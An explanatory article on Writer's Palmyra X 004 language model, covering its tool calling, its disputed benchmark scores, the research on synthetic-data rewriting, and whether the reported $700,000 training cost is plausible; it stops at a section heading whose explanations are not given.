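# Palmyra X 004: Writer's synthetic-data model and its reported $700,000 training cost

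## What was Palmyra X 004, and how good was it at using tools?

Palmyra X 004, also sold as Palmyra X4, is a large language model for business software that the San Francisco company Writer released on 9 October 2024. Its main selling point was tool calling, also known as function calling, in which the model outputs a structured request, for instance to look up a customer's record or open a support ticket, and other software carries it out. Writer said the model did this more accurately than any model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. It also said that training on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written or rewritten, had kept the cost to about $700,000.

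May Habib and Waseem AlShikh founded Writer in mid-2020. It began as a tool for marketing teams, according to a profile in VentureBeat. By 2024 it was selling large companies its own Palmyra models, a system for searching their documents, controls on what the models could write, and tools for building applications with or without code. In its press release for Palmyra X 004, Writer named Accenture, Intuit, L'Oreal and Vanguard among its hundreds of customers, and ICONIQ Growth, Insight Partners and Balderton Capital among its investors.

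A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and VentureBeat reported at the launch that Palmyra X 004 had around 150 billion. Training usually starts with pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, takes much less computing, and adapts the model for particular uses. Developers mostly teach tool calling in post-training, from examples of requests and the calls that answer them.

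Palmyra X 004 could take in 128,000 tokens at once, a context window the same size as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to SiliconANGLE's *Writer releases Palmyra X 004 next-gen generative AI model* (2024). The model could write code, and it came with built-in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to use in its answer. Writer promised to add structured output, meaning replies in a fixed format that another program can read, within a few weeks. Image and audio input were still in beta, and they seem never to have left beta in this model, since Writer's later product page, *Palmyra X4*, lists text as the only input and output.

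### How a tool call works

*Introducing actions with Palmyra X4* (Julien, 2024), Writer's launch post for developers, illustrated the mechanism with a function named `get_product_info`, which requests a product's details from a company's own systems. The example below also draws on the step-by-step guide in Writer's documentation.

1. The developer writes the function in ordinary code and describes it to the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The description gives the function's name, a sentence on what it does, and the inputs it needs. Here there is one required input, a number called `product_id`.
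2. The developer sends this description to the model along with the user's question, which asks for the name of product 12345. A setting called `tool_choice` stands at "auto", which leaves the model free to call a tool or to answer directly.
3. The model outputs a request in place of an answer. It names the function and fills in the argument, in effect `get_product_info(product_id=12345)`. Had the user left out the product number, the model would be supposed to ask for it.
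4. The developer's code reads the request, runs the function and receives the product's data.
5. The code adds both the request and the result to the message history and sends everything back to the model, which can now write a reply containing the product's name.

The model only writes text. The developer's program runs the function and accesses the company's database, so the developer can check the arguments in step 4 or hold back a payment until a person approves it. Tests of the model can therefore check whether it picks the wrong function, fills in the wrong arguments, or calls a function when none of those available fits the question.

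Writer's retrieval tool works differently. Julien described it as "self-executing", meaning that the developer neither writes nor runs a function. The developer passes the identifier of a Knowledge Graph, Writer's name for its indexed store of a company's documents, and Writer's servers search it and return a finished answer. In Writer's example, a user asks for a comparison of third-quarter product figures with last year's, and the model calls the retrieval tool without being told to. LangChain's *Writer Tools*, part of the documentation for a popular library for building applications on language models, warns that developers cannot invoke the retrieval tool on its own or use it as a link in a chain, because it runs on Writer's server.

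Developers could also give the model other Writer applications to use as tools. For example, a customer might have built one no-code app that drafts emails and another that answers medical questions with Palmyra Med, Writer's healthcare model. The developer lists each app among the tools by its application ID, and the model's choice of app appears in `tool_calls`, the same part of the response as an ordinary function call. Writer says developers can use this to chain several apps together and combine their outputs with calls to outside services.

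A single request may need more than one call. If a user asks about two products, the model can output both lookups at once, and the code can run these parallel calls at the same time. Calls are sequential when a later one needs data from an earlier one. Writer's favorite example was a product manager sorting feature requests. The model gathers customer feedback from Zendesk, a customer-support system, runs it through a prioritization tool, and then creates a ticket in Jira, where software teams track their work. The software has to go through steps 3 to 5 several times for a sequence like this, and a mistake in the first round causes errors in later rounds. That makes long chains much harder than single calls, and the difference matters for Writer's scores.

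### The five scores

Writer announced three scores for Palmyra X 004 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test maintained by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. The model scored 78.76% overall, 87.93% for forming calls and 88.27% for executing them. Writer said the overall score put the model "nearly 20%" ahead of competitors.

To score how well a model forms calls, the checker parses each call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a map of its parts, and compares the function's name and arguments with the function's documentation and a list of acceptable answers. It does not run the call, so the test can grow to thousands of functions without anyone connecting thousands of live services. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists this method among the benchmark's main contributions. For the execution score,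 the checker runs the call and examines the result. *ChatGLM* (2024) describes a third kind of question, which offers the model functions that do not suit the user's request. The model passes by recognizing this. The overall score is a weighted average of the categories.

Writer's 78.76% is a weighted average, but it is about nine points below both of the other scores Writer reported. A weighted average cannot be lower than every score that goes into it, so the model must have scored below 78.76% in at least one other category. Writer's announcement gave no score for any such category.

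The other two numbers, 86.1% and 81.3%, came from HELM, a family of benchmarks from Stanford University. HELM Lite covers reading and question answering, school and competition mathematics, legal and medical questions, and translation into English. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, saw no sensible way to average such different measures, so their main figure is a mean win rate, which is how often a model outscores another model on the same task, averaged over the tasks. Writer presented its 86.1% simply as a score, but it is almost certainly a win rate. That would mean Palmyra X 004 outscored the other model in about 86 of every 100 pairings, not that 86% of its answers were right.

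A model's mean win rate depends on which other models it is compared with. Suppose a model beats eight of nine others on one task and four of nine on another. Its mean win rate is 67%. Add ten weak models that it beats on both tasks and the figure rises to 84%, even though its answers have not changed. Liang and colleagues say that the number means little outside its comparison set, and that HELM Lite marks models down for correct answers in the wrong format. Writer also reported a place in the top ten, which is easier to interpret, at least among the models compared that month.

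The 81.3% is an ordinary accuracy. It comes from HELM MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. (HELM Lite uses only five of the 57.)

There is good evidence that someone other than Writer ran the HELM Lite tests. A directory on a university server, from the Stanford NLP Group (2024), holds run files for Palmyra X 004 on every HELM Lite task, dated 29 August 2024, almost six weeks before the release. Habib had earlier praised this benchmark as the one closest to real business use, and an outside result near the top of it is respectable for a company of Writer's size. But HELM Lite doesn't test tool calling, so the case for the ability Writer was advertising depends entirely on the Berkeley numbers.

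### Testing the Berkeley claim

Palmyra X 004 was not yet listed on the Berkeley leaderboard when Writer announced that the model led it. The press release ranked it first without qualification. Julien's post of the same day referred to "early results" and a "listing coming soon", as did Writer's companion post for business readers, *Introducing intelligent actions with Palmyra X4* (2024). The scores therefore came from Writer, presumably from its own run of Berkeley's public test code. VentureBeat's launch article nonetheless presented 78.76% as a leaderboard score.

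The reported lead of "nearly 20%" is harder to explain. It implies that the best rival scored about 59% if the figure means percentage points, or about 66% if it means a proportion. *Hammer* (2024) reproduces the leaderboard from 20 September 2024, nineteen days before the launch, and neither score fits it. OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-Preview led with 85.79%, and the small GPT-4o mini had 83.35%. Palmyra X 004's 78.76% would have ranked below nineteenth place, behind an open model with only 7 billion parameters.

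The test had changed at about the time of the launch. Berkeley's team has revised the leaderboard repeatedly, and each revision made high scores harder to get. Version 2 added "live" questions contributed by users, partly because models might have seen the original questions in training. Version 3 added multi-turn tasks, in which the model works through several rounds of calls and results. Four snapshots of the leaderboard show the effect on the top score. The earliest is from July 2024, when the chip company Groq announced a tool-calling version of Meta's Llama 3, as summarized in OODA Loop's *Groq’s open-source Llama AI model tops leaderboard, outperforming GPT-4o and Claude*. The latest two appear in *APIGen-MT* (2025) and *LoopTool* (2025), research papers on training models to call tools.

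| Date | Tasks in the overall score | Leading model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Single-turn | Llama-3-Groq-70B-Tool-Use | 90.76% | OODA Loop |
| 20 September 2024 | Single-turn | GPT-4-0125-Preview | 85.79% | *Hammer* |
| 3 April 2025 | Single-turn and multi-turn | xLAM-2-70b-fc-r | 78.19% | *APIGen-MT* |
| 14 June 2025 | Single-turn and multi-turn | xLAM-2-70b-fc-r | 78.45% | *LoopTool* |

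A score of 78.76% is middling on one version of the test but would have ranked first on another. Writer's chart caption describes calls made "in one step (single-turn)", which suggests that Writer used the older kind of task.

A rough calculation also suggests that Palmyra X 004's 78.76% was not a version 3 score. *STAR* (2026) lists the main parts of a version 3 score as the original single-turn questions, the live single-turn questions, and the multi-turn tasks. In the rows of the June 2025 leaderboard that *LoopTool* reprints, each model's overall score is within about a point and a half of the simple average of the three. GPT-4o, for example, had about 87%, 79% and 50%, and an overall score just under 72%. If Palmyra X 004 scored 88% on the original questions, in line with Writer's figures, and a generous 85% on the live ones, it would have needed about 63% on the multi-turn tasks to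 reach 78.76% overall. In April 2025, *APIGen-MT* reported 36% on those tasks for OpenAI's o1 and 41% for GPT-4o. Writer could conceivably have been that far ahead of everyone in October 2024, but the result would have been remarkable, and Writer would surely have advertised it by name.

The likelier explanation is that Writer compared its own single-turn score with rivals' overall scores from version 3, which the multi-turn tasks had lowered. That comparison would give almost any competent model a lead as large as the one Writer reported. This is an inference, since the text of the announcement does not identify the version behind the rivals' scores, but no other reading fits both the caption and the September leaderboard.

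SourceForge's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025), a copy of the project's release notes from January 2025, records that a contributor with the username samjulien added support for Palmyra X 004. The username matches the byline on Writer's launch post. Models were normally added this way. The project's package page, PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, invites developers to write the connecting code for a model and submit it. Such code makes it possible to test a model, but the release notes contain no score, so they don't show how well Palmyra X 004 performed.

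In April 2025 the two best overall scores on the board were 78.19% and 75.83%, both from the xLAM family that *APIGen-MT* introduced, so Palmyra X 004 either scored below 75.83% or was not listed. In June it was not among the top eleven in *LoopTool*'s table, where eleventh place scored 68.73%. Berkeley's team had corrected many test questions in the meantime, which shifts all the scores somewhat. Even so, no board that Berkeley compiled shows the wide lead over the whole field that was originally claimed. Nobody outside Writer appears to have published a tool-calling score for the model.

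Test settings are another problem with scores that a developer produces alone. According to its PyPI page, the current version of the test counts every skipped category as zero in its summary columns. Another option grades only the questions that the model attempted, and the page warns that scores from that option may not match the official ones. Two people could therefore run the same model honestly and report quite different totals. Writer has since accepted the general point. Its *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), on a later model, cautions that "such scores are creatures of their harness" (the software that runs the test) and that numbers from different harnesses are not directly comparable.

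Some of the 2024 claim holds up. On the September 2024 board, the strongest models scored roughly 81% to 86% for forming calls and 87% to 89% for executing them. If Writer ran the same questions, its scores of 87.93% and 88.27% put Palmyra X 004 level with the best models of the time on single calls, slightly ahead in forming them and slightly behind in executing them. That is a real achievement for a small developer, though many models had this skill by then. Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks. The Zendesk-to-Jira workflow in Writer's launch material resembles those long tasks, and none of Writer's published scores measures that kind of work separately.

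### Availability in late 2026

Writer was still selling the model at the start of December 2026. Its documentation lists the price as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and repeats all five scores from 2024, including the lead of nearly 20%. On the same page, Writer says it will deprecate the model on 14 December 2026 and directs customers to its successor, Palmyra X6.

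Amazon's cloud business, AWS, will support the model a little longer, until 9 March 2027, on Bedrock, its service for renting out other companies' models. AWS added it in April 2025, as announced in *Writer’s Palmyra X5 and X4 models are now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). The current model card, AWS's *Palmyra X4*, lists it as "Legacy" and confirms that it handles text only. The card also notes that the model cannot call tools while streaming (showing a reply piece by piece as it writes), which is awkward for a model that Writer built around tools.

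## How was synthetic data used, and can it make training cheaper?

Writer said that a proprietary model called Instruct-Adapt-X produced structured training data for Palmyra X 004, and that an "early stopping mechanism" let training end after a small percentage of the data that other leading models had used. In its press release, Writer did not specify the amount of data, the point at which training stopped, or whether the synthetic text was used in pretraining or only in post-training.

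### Early stopping

Ordinary early stopping is an old technique in which the developer sets aside some data that the model never trains on, measures the model's error on it at intervals, and halts the run when that error stops falling. Past that point the model is mostly memorizing its training examples. The rule works well for small datasets that a model trains on many times. It rarely halts a pretraining run, because a large model sees most of its text only once or a few times and the error keeps falling slowly as long as training continues. The developer can still stop early, but has to decide that the remaining gains aren't worth the cost. Matan-Paul Shetrit, a product director at Writer, described something like this to SiliconANGLE (2025) at the release of the next model, Palmyra X5, when he said Writer cut costs by stopping training when it saw no returns.

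It isn't clear which model the mechanism applied to. According to the press release, Writer used it when training its models. But according to Julien's launch post, it was part of Instruct-Adapt-X, the model that made the data. If so, it may not have shortened the main training run.

Writer does not appear to have published a technical paper on the mechanism it used for Palmyra X 004. The closest is an earlier paper on instruction tuning, the part of post-training where a model learns to answer requests instead of just continuing the text. In *Becoming self-instruct*, AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to tell answers from continuations. They then tuned two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, on about 410,000 examples. The share of responses that looked like answers leveled off at 90% to 95% after about 8,000 examples, or 2% of the data.

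That would fit the "small percentage" in the press release, but nothing Writer has published connects the paper to Palmyra X 004. The score measures only tone, since AlShikh and colleagues deliberately excluded the quality of the answers. A rule like this shortens instruction tuning, which is cheap compared with pretraining.

### What Writer meant by synthetic data

In June 2024 Writer released a model with almost the same name, InstructAdapt-X, which it had fine-tuned from a model by the French company Mistral. Writer says the model turns raw text into instruction-tuning examples, such as a question and answer about an article, a summary or a paraphrase. The published samples vary in quality. In one, based on a press release about Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia, the question is what sentiment the text expresses "for the movie", and the answer is "positive". The listed tasks don't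 include tool calling, so if this is the same model as Instruct-Adapt-X, which is likely but unconfirmed, Writer probably got its tool-calling examples from somewhere else.

AlShikh, Writer's chief technology officer, has described a broader process. He told Krietzberg, in *Smaller but deeper*, that Writer downloaded, classified and cleaned real data. A model with 7 billion parameters then rephrased it in a clearer, more straightforward way. In a CNBC article republished as NBC Philadelphia's *AI startup Writer, currently fundraising at a $1.9 billion valuation*, he similarly said that Writer starts from "real, factual data" and does not have a model generate data at random.

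The term "synthetic data" also covers two quite different practices. A developer can have a model write a textbook chapter on a topic such as the laws of motion, in which case the facts come from the model's memory, along with any mistakes. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's skill and is called distillation. When a model rewrites a document, most of the facts come from the document and the rewriter mainly supplies the wording. Palmyra X 004 was about twenty times larger than the rewriter AlShikh described, so it probably learned little from the rewritten pages that wasn't already in the originals.

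Writer's statements about how much of the data was synthetic are hard to reconcile. AlShikh (2025) wrote in *Synthetic data* in January 2025 that Palmyra X 004 was "trained entirely on synthetic data". He also wrote that synthetic data can replace up to 80% of real data without any loss, but cited no experiment for the figure. He recommended using synthetic data alongside real data, and constantly mixing in new real data so that models don't degrade.

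These statements are compatible if "entirely" means that every document went through the rewriter, and the rest is general advice that Writer didn't follow for this model. AlShikh also wrote that Writer clearly documents its data-generation processes for users and partners, but the company does not seem to have published the sources or volume of the text behind Palmyra X 004. It has said that it used no customer data for Palmyra X5, according to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*.

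### How rewriting could save money

The computing needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads. If rewriting puts more learnable content into each token, the model needs fewer tokens to reach the same ability, and the training cost falls in proportion. The method saves money overall only if the shorter training run saves more than the rewriting costs.

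Rewriting makes text denser. *From Data to Device* (2026), a project to build a German-language model for phones, used an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of mediocre web text. The result was 73 billion tokens long, probably because the model dropped repetition and chatter.

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested whether density helps in *BeyondWeb* (2025), training models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. A model trained twice on the same good web text averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. Replacing the second pass with plain summaries of the text raised the average to 46.7%. DatologyAI's own method, which rewrites text in many styles and formats, reached 50.4%. Density therefore explains some, but not most, of the benefit. Format probably explains a little more. The researchers estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational,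 while most user prompts and benchmark items are questions. Adding conversational text helped modestly, with quickly diminishing returns.

### What the experiments found

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, is the closest published match to the process AlShikh described. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite web pages. They then trained more than 1,000 small models on original text, synthetic text and mixtures, and measured how well each model predicted unseen text from a range of sources. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text, models reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%. Models trained only on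 textbooks that the Mistral model had made up did clearly worse than models trained on web text.

The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters. The trend lines that Kang and colleagues fitted suggest that purely rewritten text falls behind web text as models grow. If that trend continued, a model of 150 billion parameters trained only on rewritten text would do worse than one trained on web text. But such a model would be fifty times larger than the largest one tested, and Kang and colleagues say their results need checking at that scale.

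Rewritten text did better on its own in a study led by the AI company Hugging Face. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a small model to rewrite web pages in four formats. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

| Format of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
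|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages scored 11.82, and rewritten text alone scored higher in every format. But DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.77, and only the math problems beat that without original text mixed in. Adding original text raised scores in all four formats. In a separate test, scores peaked when 60% to 80% of the text was rewritten, and they were still above DCLM's at 90%. AlShikh's 80% looks reasonable by this measure.

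The two studies probably disagree about the best share because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well a model predicts ordinary prose, and training on original web text helps with that. Niklaus and colleagues mostly tested question answering, which their rewritten formats resemble. Their models improved on factual questions and reading comprehension but did worse on some tests of common sense. A company whose customers mainly want answers from their own documents might accept that trade-off.

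The largest published speedups probably overstate the benefit of rewriting alone. DatologyAI reported that a model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of DatologyAI's data to match the result of 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public web dataset, which is a speedup of 7.7 times. But RedPajama has had little filtering, and DatologyAI's rewriter worked from a high-quality selection of a different dataset, so the figure includes the benefit of choosing better pages. Meta's comparison also used unfiltered web text. Writer says it cleaned its data before rewriting it, so rewriting probably saved less training than these figures suggest.

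*From Data to Device* offers some support for training on rewritten text alone. In its tests, 2.7-billion-parameter models trained only on rewritten low-quality German text matched but did not outperform models trained on better German originals. Rewriting is therefore useful in languages where good text is scarce.

Other research focuses on saving data, which can raise computing costs. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrasing let a 300-million-parameter model reach the same error with 1.48 times less real text. The researchers treated computing as unlimited and generated many versions of the same documents.

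### The cost of rewriting

AlShikh's choice of a small model for rewriting text looks sound. Kang and colleagues got no better data from a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. DatologyAI saw little gain beyond 3 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was enough for most purposes.

The cost depends heavily on the size of the rewriter. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They report that an earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens. If a GPU-hour costs $2, the smaller model's run cost about $29,000 and REWIRE's cost about $704,000, which is close to what Writer reported for the whole of Palmyra X 004.

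If computing grows in proportion to model size, the cheaper project's figures imply that a 7-billion-parameter rewriter would need about 60,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000, for the same 486 billion tokens. That is about a fifth of the computing needed to train a 150-billion-parameter model on that text once, assuming the model uses every parameter on every token and the training chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Rewriting would then save computing overall if it cut the number of training tokens needed by more than a sixth. Writer could also reuse the text for later models.

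AlShikh has stressed clarity and cleanliness, but text rewritten too consistently for those qualities can be less useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues compared two models that rewrote web pages as math problems. One, from the Qwen family, followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while the other, SmolLM2, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's text were still better, apparently because the text was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same word.

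### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data also concerns loss of variety. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before, rare facts and phrasings disappear first and the text eventually degenerates, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that collapse happens when synthetic data replaces the real data. They found that the error stays below a fixed limit if each generation's output is added to the original data instead.

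Palmyra X 004, as AlShikh described it, doesn't quite match either case. Rewritten text replaced the originals, as in the experiments that ended in collapse. But there was only one round of rewriting, and each document carried information from a real source, so errors could not build up over generations. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse after a single round of training on rewritten text, although training on made-up textbooks did produce the pattern that collapse theories predict.

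Collapse was therefore probably less of a risk for Writer than losing most of the savings by training only on rewritten text. If the pretraining data was literally "entirely" synthetic, the Meta results suggest that rewriting saved little or nothing compared with using ordinary web text. A large saving is plausible if Writer mixed in original text, as AlShikh advises others to do.

### The documented pipeline for Palmyra X6

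Writer has described only one of its data pipelines in detail, the one for Palmyra X6, in the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* of August 2026. Palmyra X6 is built on another developer's pretrained model, so Writer only had to make post-training data. The data consists of records of a model working through tasks with tools, and Writer made them as follows:

1. A teacher model completes a task. Software reduces its work to a sanitized demonstration, which keeps the outline of the reasoning and the order of the tools but leaves out the final answer and hides the numbers, dates and tool inputs.
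2. The student model reads the demonstration and attempts the task itself with live tools. It has to get every value from its own tool calls, and it has up to six attempts.
3. A judge model compares the whole attempt with the teacher's answer three times, and the majority verdict decides whether the attempt passes.
4. A filter rejects attempts that copied. It looks for mentions of the demonstration, heavy overlap with the teacher's wording, and answers given without using any tools.

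The student makes its own attempts because training a model on another model's text can damage its existing abilities. The pipeline uses a teacher's strategy, so it is closer to distillation than to the rewriting AlShikh described in 2024. It also uses far less data than pretraining. One data mix Writer tried had about 608 records, and a stricter filter cut another to 240. These records are post-training data for a model released almost two years after Palmyra X 004, so they are not evidence of how Writer made the earlier model.

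## What does the $700,000 figure cover, and is it plausible?

Writer told CNBC that it had spent about $700,000 to train Palmyra X 004, "including the data and GPUs". The figure appeared in CNBC's *AI startup Writer, currently fundraising at a $1.9 billion valuation*, published the same day as Writer's press release. The release did not include a sum and claimed only that Writer had trained the model "at a fraction of the cost reported by major AI labs".

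AlShikh told VentureBeat that the GPU time cost under a million dollars for "something above 100 billion parameters". VentureBeat gave a more exact size of around 150 billion, which Krietzberg repeated a month later. AlShikh's cost figure is compatible with CNBC's $700,000, although his covers only computing and CNBC's also covers data. Writer had a reason to publicize a low number, because it was trying to raise up to $200 million and CNBC reported that its cheap training had caught investors' attention.

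Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. VCPost's *AI Startup Writer Debuts New Model Using Synthetic Data* cited CNBC but said that the $700,000 covered all expenses, including "manpower", which CNBC had not mentioned. Data Phoenix gave the figure as the cost "to develop" the model, not just to train it. Krietzberg compared it with the roughly $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on computing for training in 2024. OpenAI's figure is more than 4,000 times as large, but it covers a year of training at a company working on many models, so the ratio is a poor guide to what any one of them cost.

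### One run or the whole project

The final-run cost covers the computing used in the training run that produced the released model. The full development cost adds experiments, failed runs, data, staff and any earlier model the new one builds on. Both figures are legitimate, but they can differ greatly.

*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) put the cost of one training run of a 340-million-parameter model at about $10,000, and the "fully-loaded" cost, which covered ten runs of each of two configurations, at $200,000. That ratio doesn't apply directly to a 150-billion-parameter model, because developers don't train a model that large twenty times and do most of their experiments on smaller versions.

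*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that chips and staff were the largest expenses for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Writer's small research team grew from 6 to 15 people, according to AWS's *WRITER scales distributed AI model training using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*. But even six researchers at $250,000 a year each, which is probably low for San Francisco, would cost $700,000 in under six months. VCPost's version of the claim is therefore very unlikely, and the rest of this section treats the $700,000 as the cost of computing and data.

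### What $700,000 would buy

Anyone can estimate the computing for a training run from two numbers, the model's parameters and the tokens it reads:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, but the omitted part was only about 2% of the total in the pretraining run that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. Writer uses the same formula for its own models.

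The estimate also depends on the rental price and speed of the chips. The standard training chip in 2024 was Nvidia's H100. According to Cheah's *$2 H100s*, renting one cost about $2.85 an hour at the start of that year. By August, bidders could rent one for short periods at $1 to $2 an hour, while large clusters with fast connections still cost $2.90 or more per chip, so $2.50 is a fair middle value. Meta got 380 to 430 trillion FLOPs per second from each H100 when it trained its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is around 40% of the chip's theoretical peak, and 400 trillion (4×10¹⁴) is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project.

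1. At $2.50 an hour, $700,000 buys 280,000 GPU-hours. That is 512 chips running for about 23 days.
2. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, those hours provide about 4×10²³ FLOPs.
3. A dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter on every token, needs 6 × 150 billion FLOPs per token, or 9×10¹¹.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives about 450 billion tokens, or 3 tokens per parameter.

Three tokens per parameter is very few by 2024 standards. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. They found that the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla rule after the model that tested it. Under this rule, a model with 150 billion parameters would need 3 trillion tokens, and the run would cost about $4.7 million at the same price and speed.

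The rule describes the best use of a budget, so a developer can ignore it and still get a working model. But it makes Writer's reported choice look odd, because the best dense model for $700,000 under the rule has about 58 billion parameters and trains on about 1.2 trillion tokens. That model would also be much cheaper to run for customers.

Different assumptions change the result considerably but do not bring it to 20. The table shows how many tokens $700,000 would buy for a dense 150-billion-parameter model.

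| Price per H100-hour | Useful FLOPs per second | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.90 | 200 trillion | 190 billion | 1.3 |
| $2.90 | 400 trillion | 390 billion | 2.6 |
| $2.50 | 400 trillion | 450 billion | 3.0 |
| $1.50 | 400 trillion | 750 billion | 5.0 |
| $1.00 | 430 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 8.0 |

The slow case in the top row is realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% of peak speed for pretraining on newer chips, or 18% including time lost to restarts. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOPs per second, so 20% would be about 200 trillion. The bottom row combines the cheapest short-term rent with Meta's best speed, and a project needing hundreds of connected chips for weeks would struggle to get both.

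Using older chips wouldn't change the cost much. *ALLaM* (2024), on a family of Arabic and English models, reports 135 to 167 trillion FLOPs per second on the A100, the H100's predecessor. At 150 trillion, an A100 would have to rent for about 94 cents an hour to match the cost per FLOP of an H100 at $2.50 an hour.

AlShikh's looser numbers allow for more training tokens. A million dollars would pay to train a model of exactly 100 billion parameters on 960 billion tokens, almost 10 per parameter. CNBC's wording allows for fewer, because its $700,000 includes the cost of the data. If Writer rewrote every token with a 7-billion-parameter model, at the rewriting rate estimated above, the money would run out at about 375 billion tokens.

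### The $4.6 million comparison

CNBC compared the $700,000 with "estimates of $4.6 million for a similarly sized OpenAI model", but named neither the model nor the source of the estimates. The model was probably GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and is about the same size as Palmyra X 004. The source was probably *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 post by Li for the GPU-rental company Lambda, which estimated that a single training run of GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of its newer models, and the rumored figure for GPT-4 was 1.8 trillion parameters.

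Li started from the 3.14×10²³ FLOPs needed to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, then assumed that Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, would run at 28 trillion FLOPs per second and rent for $1.50 an hour. At that speed, one chip would take 355 years to complete the training run.

Under the assumptions above, an H100 does about 14 times as much work per hour for 1.7 times the price, so the same GPT-3 run would have cost about $550,000 in 2024, less than Writer reported spending. If CNBC used Li's estimate, cheaper computing accounts for the entire gap between $4.6 million and $700,000, and the comparison is not evidence that synthetic data saved money.

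$700,000 is a believable price for a training run of this general size. It would have bought Writer about 28% more computing than OpenAI used for GPT-3, which trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. But GPT-3 was four years old by 2024, and Writer was comparing its model with the best of that year.

### What Writer disclosed about its next model

Writer has since published much more detailed figures for a different model, Palmyra X5, which it released in April 2025, six months after Palmyra X 004. The figures are in Writer's report for the December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is run by a Stanford research center and scores AI developers on how much they reveal. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Writer among the seven companies that submitted their own reports for that edition.

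Palmyra X5 is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. In answers published by Stanford CRFM, Writer reported 456 billion total parameters and about 50 billion active ones. Writer pretrained the model on 4 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on another 80 billion. Only the active parameters count in the formula, so Writer put the final run at 1.2×10²⁴ FLOPs. Experiments and other runs brought the total to 3×10²⁵ FLOPs, 25 times as much.

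These figures conflict with others in the same report. Writer said the final run took 340,000 GPU-hours. To do 1.2×10²⁴ FLOPs in that time, each chip would have had to average 980 trillion operations per second, which is 99% of the H100's peak in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 can go faster in 8-bit arithmetic, but Writer also said some of the chips were A100s, which have about a third of the H100's 16-bit peak and no 8-bit mode suited to training. Elsewhere in the report, it said all 512 were H100s. At a more typical 400 trillion operations per second, the run would have taken about 830,000 GPU-hours.

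The total is further off. At $2.50 an hour and 400 trillion FLOPs per second, 3×10²⁵ FLOPs would cost about $52 million, but Writer reported spending $6 million on compute. The index gave Writer the point for each answer because it awards points for disclosing numbers and doesn't check whether they agree. At least one of Writer's figures for tokens, active parameters, hours or money must be wrong, which is a reason for caution about the much more limited information on Palmyra X 004.

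### What could explain the low figure

Writer does not appear to have published Palmyra X 004's token count or number of active parameters, which would mostly settle whether the $700,000 figure is plausible. The figure has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

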